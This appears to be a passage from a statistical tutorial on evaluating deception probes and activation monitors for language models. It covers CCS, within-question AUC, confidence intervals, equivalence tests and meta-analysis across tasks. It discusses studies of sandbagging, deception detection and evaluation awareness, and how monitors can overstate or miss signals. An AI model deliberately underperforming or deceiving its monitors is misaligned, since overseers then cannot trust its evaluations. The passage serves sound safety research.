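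The two texts differ in which one is true, but also in their last word. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues subtracted the mean of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both close to one half. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

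½ [p(yes version) + 1 − p(no version)] > ½.

This is the same as asking whether p(yes version) is higher than p(no version), so every answer is a forced choice within a matched pair. With a linear probe, subtracting the means takes one constant off all "Yes" logits and another off all "No" logits. This cancels a general bias towards either word, as subtracting 1.5 would cancel the bias towards A.

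Over ten datasets and five models, CCS had a mean accuracy of 71.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, and 67.2% after the researchers shifted the threshold so that each of the two answers was given half the time. The models' bias towards one answer therefore accounted for over half of CCS's apparent advantage over their own answers. In another test, adding a prefix of wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

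CCS uses unlabelled data, so it cannot determine which side of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. Reported accuracy therefore cannot fall below 50%, and random answers to 400 balanced test questions would average about 52%. This hardly matters at 80%, but it inflates results close to chance.

A more serious problem is that the training objective does not refer to truth. Any property that holds for exactly one version of each question satisfies it, such as agreement with an opinion quoted in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that the most prominent difference left after subtracting the means may not be the knowledge researchers are looking for. Matching the pairs removes what the two versions share, but the probe can still use any difference between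 them.

### Ranking the answers to one question

The same idea gives a finer measure when each question has more than two answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three open-weight models. Another model labelled the answers right or wrong. For each question, the researchers computed K, the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

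They compared a linear probe with scores based on the model's output probabilities. One example question is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. The table below shows how Gemma 2 9B did on it. The third column is the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Answer | Right or wrong | Model's probability of "correct" | Probe |
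|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | right | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | right | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | wrong | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. The model's own verdicts rank five correctly and tie on one. K gives no credit for ties, so the verdicts' K is 5/8, whereas their AUC for the question would be 5.5/8. (A score that is the same for every answer would have a K of 0 but an AUC of 0.5.) However, the probe's probabilities are all below 0.5, so if it judged each answer separately at that threshold, it would reject both right answers along with the wrong ones.

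In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average K than any of the output-based scores. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama. For Llama, asking the model to verify answers recovered much of what the probe found. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe for this kind of comparison. They took questions that the model answers correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one, so that the probe would learn to distinguish answers, not just recognise questions the model can answer.

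For this kind of data, the AUC over all questions can also be higher than the ranking accuracy within questions. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a score that is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. If a model gets 9 out of 10 answers right on the easy question and 1 out of 10 on the hard one, the AUC over all 20 answers is 0.90, although the score can't distinguish any two answers to the same question.

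*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured this effect by splitting the AUC of several certainty scores into pairs from the same question and pairs from different questions. For the logit gap, the right answer scored higher in 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs. The overall AUC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure because 99% of the pairs came from different questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern for a probe. On every dataset, its AUC within questions was well above chance but lower than its overall AUC, and counting how often the model gave an answer ranked the answers about as well as the probe did.

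Whether offsets lower or raise the overall AUC depends on how they relate to the label. If every prompt has one lie and one truth, the offsets are the same for both classes, so they only add noise. If some questions have mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones, a score can get a high overall AUC by reflecting which question was asked.

Comparing within questions removes that shortcut but can leave others. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's activations, before it states an answer, predict whether that answer will be right. In matched pairs of a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, a baseline that used log-probabilities and features of the question fell to 52%, about chance. The activation probe ranked 71% of 237 pairs correctly. But in 78% of these pairs, the right attempt stated its final answer later than the wrong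 one, and a simple word-count method that used only the text got 76%. The probe may therefore have detected how far along the attempt was.

### Probing the moment of decision

A probe can also read the activations as a model makes a forced choice. *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress* (Zhao, Han and Hovy, 2026) did this with models that process both images and text. Each model saw an image with two captions, one correct and one with a changed object, attribute or relation, and answered "A" or "B". The researchers ran every pair in both orders and recorded the activations just before the answer.

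The last two columns of this table follow from the accuracies in the first three.

| Model | Right, correct caption is A | Right, correct caption is B | Right in both orders | Wrong in both | Choice changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 96.7% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 93.3% | 85.0% | 80.1% | 1.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 90.4% | 91.3% | 83.9% | 2.2% | 13.9% |
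| Gemma3-4B | 84.0% | 93.4% | 78.7% | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 92.7% | 90.3% | 84.9% | 1.9% | 13.2% |

Qwen3VL-2B leans towards A and Gemma3-4B towards B, though much less than the model in the invented example. Most errors occur in only one of the two orders, so comparing the logit gaps from both orders would probably correct many of them.

Zhao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model got right both times. For these, they measured how far the activations moved from a reference state when the second caption contradicted the image, and subtracted the movement for a caption that was only reworded. This excess, averaged over the two orders, was positive for all five models and ranged from 0.009 to 0.129 in cosine distance. They do not take it as a sign that the model is about to fail, since a larger movement might just mean that the model distinguishes the captions more clearly.

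They also report the mean excess divided by its standard deviation across items, which is between 2.0 and 5.5. If the excess is roughly normal, the contradictory caption causes the larger movement in at least about 98% of items. This is again a comparison within matched pairs. Gemma3-4B has the smallest mean excess but the largest standardised excess, because its excess varies so little between items. Neither figure can be converted into an AUC for recognising a contradictory caption from a single measurement without knowing how much the movements themselves vary between items.

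### More than two options

If one of *m* options is the target, picking at random is right 1/*m* of the time, which is 33% for three options and 25% for four. The chance level of AUC stays at 0.5. A score that picks the highest of *m* independent candidates is right with probability

∫ (1 − FPR)^(*m*−1) d(TPR),

since all *m* − 1 negatives have to fall below the target. With a d′ of 1 and equal spread, this is 0.76 for two options and 0.55 for four. Rescaling both figures so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1 doesn't make them equal (0.52 and 0.40), so accuracies from tests with different numbers of options are hard to compare.

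With more than two options, AUC no longer determines forced-choice accuracy. The three probes from the discussion of the ROC curve's left edge all have an AUC of 0.92, but their accuracy differs when they choose among four options. The probe whose deceptive scores vary more than its honest scores is right 88% of the time, the probe with equal spread 82%, and the probe whose honest scores vary more 79%.

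If several candidates are correct, the chance level is the share of candidates that are correct. When Gekhman and colleagues picked one of 1,000 sampled answers at random, they were right 13.3% of the time on average, rather than the 0.1% expected if only one sample were correct, because models often repeat a correct answer. The answer with the highest probe score was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's default answer. A probe that always ranked a correct answer first when there was one would have reached 44.3%, because most questions had no correct answer among the samples.

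### Choosing the figure for the use

A deployed monitor sees single responses to different prompts, so the relevant measures are the AUC over all items and the detection rate at the threshold it would use. Accuracy on matched pairs can considerably overstate the monitor's performance. In the example, that accuracy is 92% but the AUC is only 0.63. A monitor could improve its AUC by generating a second reply to the same prompt and subtracting that reply's score from the first one's. If the second reply were always honest, the AUC in the example would rise to 0.84, and it would approach 0.92 if the monitor subtracted the average score of many honest replies. But the monitor would need to know that those replies were honest, and a model that lies once in reply to a prompt may well do so again.

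When the task is to choose between candidates for the same prompt, such as picking the better of two replies for training, accuracy within prompts is the right metric. An AUC over all prompts could overstate or understate how well the probe makes these choices.

An AUC over all items can understate the signal in the activations. In the example, the AUC is 0.63 even though the signal is twice as large as the noise within each item, because offsets unrelated to deception hide it. Offsets between tasks can do the same to a pooled AUC, which puts the examples of several tasks into one list. Matched pairs show the signal more clearly if the two members of each pair differ in little besides the label.

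In a dataset like DolusChat, where every prompt has one truthful and one deceptive response, comparing the two responses to the same prompt usually makes a probe look better. Hollinsworth and colleagues found paired AUCs of 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous deception. These figures therefore probably overestimate how well the same probe would rank single responses.

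## What an AUC near 0.5 on one task shows

People draw very different conclusions when a deception probe gets an AUC of 0.52 on a new task. The table lists five, from the most modest to the most ambitious.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This probe did not rank this label on this task | A standard error, a sign and layer chosen on other data, and controls that rule out a broken test |
| The true AUC lies within a stated band around 0.5 | An equivalence test, often with hundreds of examples per class |
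| No linear probe would work | Probes trained on the task itself, with enough examples to find a signal |
| The activations carry no such information | Nonlinear probes as well, at every layer and token, and even these rarely settle it |
| The model has no such state | Labels that track the state, and experiments that change it |

### How far an AUC strays by chance

If scores have nothing to do with the label, the positives are equally likely to occupy any set of ranks. With *n*₁ positives and *n*₀ negatives, and no ties, the AUC then averages 0.5 and has a standard error of

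√((*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12 *n*₁ *n*₀)).

When a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUC has a roughly normal distribution for large samples, as *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) notes. About 95% of results therefore fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
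| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | 0.5 ± 0.18 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.5 ± 0.11 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.029 | 0.5 ± 0.06 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.065 | 0.5 ± 0.13 |

With 20 examples of each class, a useless probe can easily get an AUC of 0.65, and a probe with a true AUC of 0.65 can easily get 0.5. Adding more negatives helps only a little if positives are scarce.

For a true AUC of *A* other than 0.5, Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as

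√([*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁ *n*₀)).

*Q*₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. *Q*₁ is approximately *A*/(2 − *A*), and *Q*₂ is approximately 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). At *A* = 0.5, both are 1/3 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. At *A* = 0.85, the standard error is 0.044 with 40 examples per class and 0.036 with 60.

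DeLong's method uses the scores themselves instead of these approximations. For each positive, it takes the share of negatives that score lower, and for each negative, the share of positives that score higher. The squared standard error is the variance of the first set of shares divided by *n*₁, plus the variance of the second set divided by *n*₀. In the example with nine scores and an AUC of 0.70, the positives' shares are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the negatives' are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The squared standard error is 0.12/4 + 0.075/5 = 0.045, so the standard error is 0.21, compared with 0.19 from Hanley and McNeil's formula.

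The two methods usually agree. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared them on 40 datasets and found that they differed most on the datasets with only 8 and 16 positives. DeLong's method is preferable for comparing two probes on the same examples, because it can account for the correlation between their errors. It is also preferable when one class's scores vary much more than the other's. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two classes of 1,000 scores, both normal with mean 0 but with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The AUC averaged 0.500, the correct value, but its standard deviation was 0.0155, while the no-signal formula gives 0.0129. A test based on that formula would give a false positive in about 10% of such samples instead of 5%.

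These formulas all treat the examples as independent. Responses to the same question tend to get similar scores, so ten responses to each of 20 questions contain less information than one response to each of 200 questions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes the usual correction for proportions such as recall, which is to multiply the variance by 1 + ρ(*B* − 1), where *B* is the number of texts per group and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. With ten responses per question and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the interval becomes almost twice as wide.

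For AUC, the safer choice is a bootstrap over whole questions. It draws 20 questions at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each, computes the AUC and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of these AUCs is the interval. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the responses within each question. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* tested both methods on simulated diagnostic data with several results per subject. The 95% intervals from both contained the true AUC about 95% of the time or more. The ordinary bootstrap, which redraws single results, worked only when differences between subjects were negligible. If every question has one lie and one truth, redrawing whole questions can narrow the interval, because an offset that raises both scores partly cancels.

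Bootstrapping cannot make up for a very small sample. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on predicting loan defaults, found that bootstrap intervals for AUC were too narrow with 20 or fewer positives.

### Flipped signs and the best layer

Reversing a probe's sign turns an AUC of 0.42 into 0.58. This is legitimate if other data show which sign is right. But if the sign is chosen after seeing the test labels, the reported value is the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, which cannot be below 0.5. For scores with no signal, this value averages about 0.5 plus 0.8 standard errors, or 0.55 with 50 examples of each class and 0.57 with 20 of each. Burns and colleagues chose the better sign on each test set, which had the same effect.

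Picking the best layer on the test data can lift a null result further. If 32 layers gave independent results, the highest AUC for scores without any signal would average 0.62 with 50 examples per class. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but how much smaller depends on the model and the data. (Picking the best of many slices has the same effect.)

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on separate validation data. If there is too little data for that, the interval has to account for the selection. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) proposes a bootstrap method and compares it with DeLong intervals under the Šidák correction. This correction raises the confidence level of each interval so that, for independent results, all of them hold at once 95% of the time. With 32 layers, each interval would be ±3.16 standard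 errors instead of ±1.96. With 50 examples per class, an interval around 0.5 would widen from ±0.11 to ±0.18.

### Positive controls and shuffled labels

An AUC near 0.5 may also come from a mistake in the code. If the labels are shifted by one row, or the activations come from the wrong token, even an excellent probe will look useless. A positive control checks for such mistakes by running the same code on something a probe should detect, such as the language of the prompt.

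In 2026, an independent researcher used a check of this kind in an experiment on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The model scored 0% on multiple-choice questions both when asked to answer honestly and when asked to underperform. A model that answers honestly should get at least some questions right, so the researcher stopped to look for an error and found that the scoring code was comparing letters such as "A" with numbers such as 0.

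An easy positive control only rules out gross errors. A researcher can check whether the test could detect a weak signal by adding a small fixed vector to the activations of all the positive examples. If this added signal should produce an AUC of 0.65 but the trained probe still gets 0.5, the original result is little evidence against a weak signal.

A shuffled-label control checks for the opposite error, which is mistaking chance for signal. The researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure, including training and the choice of layer and sign. Since the shuffled labels contain no signal, the resulting AUCs show what the procedure produces by chance. If they average 0.58, an AUC of 0.58 on the real labels is not evidence that the probe found a signal.

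Shuffling the labels also gives an exact test when no training is involved. There are 126 ways to assign four "deceptive" labels to the nine example scores, and 26 of them give an AUC of 0.70 or more, so an AUC this high would arise by chance 21% of the time.

The average over shuffles can also be far below 0.5. For example, a probe that has learned nothing might give every example a score equal to the share of positives in its training data. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, and one example held out at a time, a held-out positive gets 49/99 and a held-out negative gets 50/99. Every positive scores below every negative, so the AUC is 0. Someone who saw only this AUC might conclude that the probe had found a strong but inverted signal.

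Shuffling the labels does not show whether a probe relies on style or topic, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and those features.

### Showing that an AUC is close to 0.5

An AUC that doesn't differ significantly from 0.5 may come from a useless probe or from a small sample. Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that when a small study finds no significant difference, there is a real possibility that it missed one. The claim that an AUC is close to 0.5 needs support from an equivalence test, which *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends in place of the usual inference from a high p-value.

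The researcher first states which values count as close enough to 0.5, for example 0.45 to 0.55. One test then asks whether the data are incompatible with a true AUC of 0.45 or less, and another asks the same about 0.55 or more. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the AUC is equivalent to 0.5 within that band. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the band. (The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.)

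| AUC | Examples per class | 90% interval | Conclusion for a band of 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 50 | 0.42 to 0.62 | Inconclusive |
| 0.52 | 1,000 | 0.499 to 0.541 | Equivalent to 0.5 |
| 0.53 | 2,000 | 0.515 to 0.545 | Equivalent to 0.5, although significantly different from it |
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.55 to 0.65 | Significantly above 0.5, not equivalent |

If the true AUC is 0.5, about 570 examples per class give an 80% chance of passing this test. With a band of 0.4 to 0.6, about 145 per class are enough, but many deception datasets are smaller than that. The smallest one used by Natarajan and colleagues has 54 responses. If these were split equally between the classes and the observed AUC were 0.5, the 90% interval would run from 0.37 to 0.63.

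The width of the band around 0.5 should depend on the smallest effect that matters, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls the smallest effect size of interest. If the scores for deceptive and honest responses are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUC of 0.60 detects only 2.5% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Someone who wants a monitor can therefore reasonably treat any AUC between 0.4 and 0.6 as useless. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents deception at all would need a narrower band, because even an AUC of 0.55 would be informative.

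### Training a probe on the task itself

An equivalence test concerns one particular probe. A transferred probe can fail because its direction is wrong for the new task, even if another direction would work well. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning data unlike the training data.)

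A logistic probe was trained on role-playing scenarios with an opportunity to lie, using layer 15 activations averaged over the tokens of each response. It was then applied to three other tasks from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its AUC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm that it had not used insider information, 0.706 when the model had to report on its trade, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. The last task had 246 deceptive and 375 honest responses, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.65, so the probe was weak there but better than chance.

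Next, Yoo and Skapars computed the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations vary most, known as principal components. They trained new probes on each target task using only each response's coordinates along these directions, and tested them on held-out responses. The AUCs were 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading tasks and 0.869 on underperformance. The information was therefore present in the activations, even within 100 directions computed from other data. The transferred probe had weighted it badly.

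Training on the role-playing data alone also produced good weights when the right components were chosen first. A search selected 8 to 15 components by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the AUC on labelled target examples. Probes trained on the role-playing data with these components reached AUCs of 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on underperformance. Because the search used target labels, Yoo and Skapars treat these figures as an upper bound on transfer.

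They then asked a language model to describe what each component responds to and to judge whether it would help detect deception elsewhere. The 19 components with the best ratings gave AUCs of 0.881 and 0.662 without any target data. But when they chose the components that a probe trained on target data relied on most, and fitted the weights on role-playing data, the AUC on underperformance fell below 0.5. So a probe can use highly informative components and still rank responses the wrong way round.

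These results come from one layer of one model and one source dataset. They are enough to refute a claim that no linear probe would work on these tasks, since that takes only one successful probe. Showing that no linear probe would work is much harder, because a probe trained on the task can also fail for lack of data.

For example, let the means of the two classes be δ = 2 standard deviations apart along one unknown direction, so that the best linear probe has an AUC of 0.92. Let each activation vector have *p* = 4,096 entries with independent noise. A probe that uses the difference between the class means, estimated from *n* training examples per class, achieves a d′ of roughly

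δ² / √(δ² + 2*p*/*n*).

The term 2*p*/*n* comes from small errors in all 4,096 estimated weights. The expected AUC is 0.56 with 25 training examples per class, 0.66 with 200, 0.79 with 1,000 and 0.88 with 5,000. If the same signal lay within a known subspace of 100 dimensions, 25 examples per class would give 0.79. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have entries, so the problem is usually less severe than in this example. Still, a near-chance result from a probe trained on 25 lies and 25 truths is very weak evidence of how well a better-trained linear probe could do. If the AUC is still rising as the training set grows, the probe has not reached its limit.

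### Separable classes with an AUC of 0.5

A score can separate the classes perfectly and still have an AUC of 0.5. Suppose half the positives score −1, the other half score 1, and all the negatives score 0. Each negative then scores below only half the positives, so half the positive-negative pairs are in the right order. Squaring the scores gives every positive a 1 and every negative a 0, which raises the AUC to 1. A deception probe could produce this pattern if exaggerating an ability raised its score and hiding an ability lowered it.

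The AUC is 0.5 here because the relation between the score and the label is not monotone, so a higher score does not consistently make the label more likely. A linear probe limited to this direction cannot fix this, because reweighting or shifting the score never puts the high and low scores on the same side of a threshold. A nonlinear probe could, as could a linear probe that uses a different direction.

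The two classes in Grendár's simulation also have an AUC of 0.5, but their scores have very different spreads. He argues that the Mann–Whitney test is therefore a test of whether the AUC is 0.5, not of whether two distributions are the same. If the deceptive responses have the larger spread, a threshold of 0.3 catches 46% of them and flags only about 0.1% of the honest ones, so the probe could be a useful monitor despite its AUC. Using the distance from zero as the score raises the AUC to 0.98. A histogram of the scores for each class would show both this pattern and the one with positives at −1 and 1.

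It is even harder to support a claim that the activations contain no information about a label, and for many labels the claim is false. The activations of the first layers, taken over all tokens, largely determine the text. If a careful reader can recognise a lie from the transcript, some function of those activations can detect it too, even if that function is too complicated for any probe to learn. The claim is more interesting for labels that the text does not settle, such as whether the model believed what it wrote. For those labels, the failure of several kinds of probe at many layers and tokens can show that the information is hard to read out, but not that it is absent.

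High probe accuracy alone isn't enough evidence that the model represents a property, either. Yoo and Skapars cite Hewitt and Liang's 2019 argument that a probe may learn the task itself or exploit superficial correlates. This argument also applies to Yoo and Skapars's own target-trained probes.

### A state that does not predict single answers

The scoring error came to light in an experiment on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt is a test. If a model underperforms whenever it recognises a test, safety evaluations will underestimate what it can do. The researcher wanted to know whether a direction for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct causes or predicts this underperformance.

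To find the direction, the researcher wrote four versions of each question, presenting it as a test or as ordinary use, in a benchmark format or a natural one. The direction was the mean activation for the test versions minus the mean for the ordinary ones. On held-out questions with the same surrounding wording, it distinguished tests from ordinary use with an AUC of about 0.99 at layer 24. With new wording and matched formats, the headline AUC was about 0.81.

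With the new wording, AUC ranged from 0.910 at layer 8 to 0.635 at layer 24. Random directions, prompt length and format alone reached about 0.64, so the direction at layer 24 did no better than these baselines. Compared only with 0.5, the layer 24 result would have looked like a modest signal.

The researcher then tested whether the direction predicts which questions the model deliberately gets wrong. Of 300 multiple-choice questions, the model answered 153 correctly when asked to be honest. When told to underperform, it got 100 of those 153 wrong and 53 right. The direction's AUC for separating the two groups was 0.54 at layer 24 and ranged from 0.42 to 0.55 across the layers tested. A baseline that used only the model's confidence in its chosen letter had an AUC of 0.48.

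The standard error is about 0.05, so neither result differs significantly from chance. The 90% interval for the direction's AUC is about 0.46 to 0.62. This rules out a strong predictor, but the interval extends above 0.6, so it does not establish equivalence to chance even within a band of 0.4 to 0.6.

It would be wrong to conclude that the model has no internal state connected with underperforming. For one thing, the labels are doubtful. The researcher also looked for deliberate errors in another way, by adding slight random noise to the model's weights and checking whether its accuracy recovered. The two methods agreed on only 82 of the 153 questions, or 54%. Label errors push an AUC towards 0.5. If a share *a* of the examples labelled positive and a share *b* of those labelled negative are truly positive, and the errors are unrelated to the score, then

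observed AUC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)(true AUC − 0.5).

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, even a perfect probe would get only 0.6.

Every question in the comparison also came with the same instruction to underperform. If the model recognised all of them as tests to the same degree, this recognition could not predict which ones it got wrong, even if it had caused every error. Because the AUC of 0.54 only reflects differences between questions, establishing whether recognition causes underperformance would require changing that recognition and observing what happens.

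The researcher also tried this by adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model answered. At layer 12, accuracy changed by 1.8 percentage points between the strongest subtraction and the strongest addition. This was less than the 5 points specified in advance, and not reliably more than the effect of 24 random directions (p = 0.20). The intervention was so mild that it hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts, so a stronger one might have had an effect. The model underperformed only because a prompt told it to, so the results might differ for a model trained to underperform without being told.

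## What a near-chance average over many tasks shows

A mean AUC near 0.5 can come from a probe that performs near chance on every task, or from one that ranks examples well on half the tasks and backwards on the other half. At the deeper layer in Moustafa and colleagues' test, for example, four AUCs between 0.13 and 0.84 averaged 0.46.

### Different results with the same mean

The table compares four hypothetical probes, each tested on ten tasks with 50 deceptive and 50 honest responses per task. Each mean AUC weights the tasks equally. The last column assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread and a separate threshold for each task.

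| AUCs on the ten tasks | Mean AUC | 95% interval for the mean of these tasks | Tasks significantly different from 0.5 | Average detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Five 0.75, five 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 10 | 4.3% |
| Nine 0.50, one 0.95 | 0.545 | 0.51 to 0.58 | 1 | 5.9% |
| All 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0 | 1.5% |

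An equivalence test on the mean AUC cannot show that a probe is useless on each task. If all ten AUCs are 0.50, nobody should use the probe as a monitor on these tasks, and the mean passes the test because its 90% interval (0.47 to 0.53) lies inside a band of 0.45 to 0.55. A single task of this size would fail because its interval would be wider. But the probe with five AUCs of 0.75 and five of 0.25 also passes the test on the mean.

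That second probe would catch 8.5% of deceptive responses on the five good tasks and about 0.05% on the others, where flagging responses at random would do better. It might be somewhat useful to someone who knows their data resemble the good tasks. Someone who doesn't know this can't tell whether a high score should make them more or less suspicious.

The probe with a single AUC of 0.95 would catch half of the deceptive responses on that task. That AUC is almost 8 standard errors above 0.5, so picking the best of ten tasks cannot explain it. Someone who discarded the probe because of its mean AUC would lose a detector that might work well for one purpose. They would still need to repeat the test on new data and check whether the probe relies on a surface cue.

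When all ten AUCs are 0.545, each is 0.8 standard errors above chance, but their mean is about 2.5 standard errors above it. This is fairly good evidence of a weak signal if the errors on the ten tasks are independent. A detection rate of 1.5% is too low to be useful for monitoring, but a researcher might take the result as a reason to train a better probe.

### Measuring the differences between tasks

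The simplest tool is a plot with one row per task, showing the AUC as a dot and its 95% interval as a horizontal line, with a vertical line at 0.5. A reader could tell all four probes apart at a glance. When tasks are unequal or noisy, though, it can be hard to judge by eye whether the dots vary more than chance would explain.

Cochran's Q measures this. If task *i* has an AUC of *A*ᵢ and a standard error of SEᵢ, then

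Q = Σ (*A*ᵢ − *Ā*)² / SEᵢ²,

where *Ā* is the average of the AUCs weighted by 1/SEᵢ². If all *k* tasks have the same true AUC, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, as *A 7-Step Guideline for Qualitative Synthesis and Meta-Analysis of Observational Studies* explains. For ten tasks, Q then averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time.

For the probe with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.25, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.0488 for every task. Every AUC is 0.25 from the mean, so Q = 10 × 0.25² / 0.0488² ≈ 262 on 9 degrees of freedom. Sampling error alone would practically never produce a Q this large.

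Q indicates whether tasks differ, but it also depends on the number and size of the tasks. The between-task variance, τ², measures how much the true AUCs vary across tasks. With equal weights, a simple estimate of τ² is the variance of the observed AUCs minus their average squared standard error. Here this is 0.0694 − 0.0024 = 0.067, so τ, the standard deviation of the true AUCs, is about 0.26.

I² is the share of the observed variation that is due to real differences rather than sampling error. It equals (Q − *df*)/Q, where *df* is the degrees of freedom, or zero if Q is smaller than *df*. In the example, it is 97%. A high I² does not necessarily mean large differences, because I² rises as the datasets grow. If true AUCs near 0.5 vary with a τ of only 0.03, I² is about 21% with 50 examples per class and 84% with 1,000. τ is therefore easier to interpret, and it is in units of AUC.

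A prediction interval turns τ into a range for the true AUC on a new, similar task. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives the formula

*M* ± *t* × √(τ² + SE(*M*)²),

where *M* is the mean, SE(*M*) is its standard error, and *t* is 2.26 for ten tasks. (Some authors use *k* − 2 degrees of freedom instead of *k* − 1, which makes *t* 2.31.)

| AUCs on the ten tasks | Q | I² | τ | 95% prediction interval |
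|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Five 0.75, five 0.25 | 262 | 97% | 0.26 | −0.12 to 1.12 |
| Nine 0.50, one 0.95 | 227 | 96% | 0.13 | 0.23 to 0.86 |
| All 0.545 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.50 to 0.59 |

The zeros come from the tidy numbers, since real AUCs would vary a little even if the true values were identical.

An AUC cannot be below 0 or above 1, so the second prediction interval includes impossible values. A common solution is to convert each AUC to log-odds, log(*A*/(1 − *A*)), do the calculation on that scale and convert the result back. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a review of models for heart patients, combines AUCs this way. With this method, the interval in the example becomes 0.06 to 0.94.

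This interval is possible but misleading, because its centre is 0.5 and none of the ten tasks lies there. The formula assumes that true effects are normally distributed, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out, but two clusters at 0.25 and 0.75 are far from normal. The interval for the probe with one success misleads in a different way, by excluding the 0.95 that the probe achieved. Readers therefore need the plot even when they have all the statistics.

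With only ten tasks, the estimate of τ is uncertain. For the AUCs of 0.75 and 0.25, the usual 95% interval for τ is about 0.17 to 0.48, again assuming normality. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends reporting such an interval because a prediction interval does not show how uncertain τ is.

Q also does not test whether the AUCs differ from 0.5. One way to test this is to divide each AUC's distance from 0.5 by the standard error for a useless probe, square the results and add them up. For ten useless probes, this sum averages 10 and exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time. The sum detects large deviations even when they are in opposite directions. It is 186 for the AUCs of 0.75 and 0.25, although their mean does not differ from chance. But it can miss small deviations in the same direction, which the mean is better at detecting. For the ten AUCs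 of 0.545, the sum is only 6, although their mean is significantly above chance.

### Weights

Medical researchers often weight each result by 1/SE², so that precise results count for more. With AUCs, this can pull the mean toward extreme values, because the standard error shrinks as the AUC approaches 0 or 1. In the example with nine AUCs of 0.50 and one of 0.95, the high AUC has a standard error of 0.023, compared with 0.058 for the others, although all ten tasks have the same number of responses. The weighted mean is 0.69, while the unweighted mean is 0.545.

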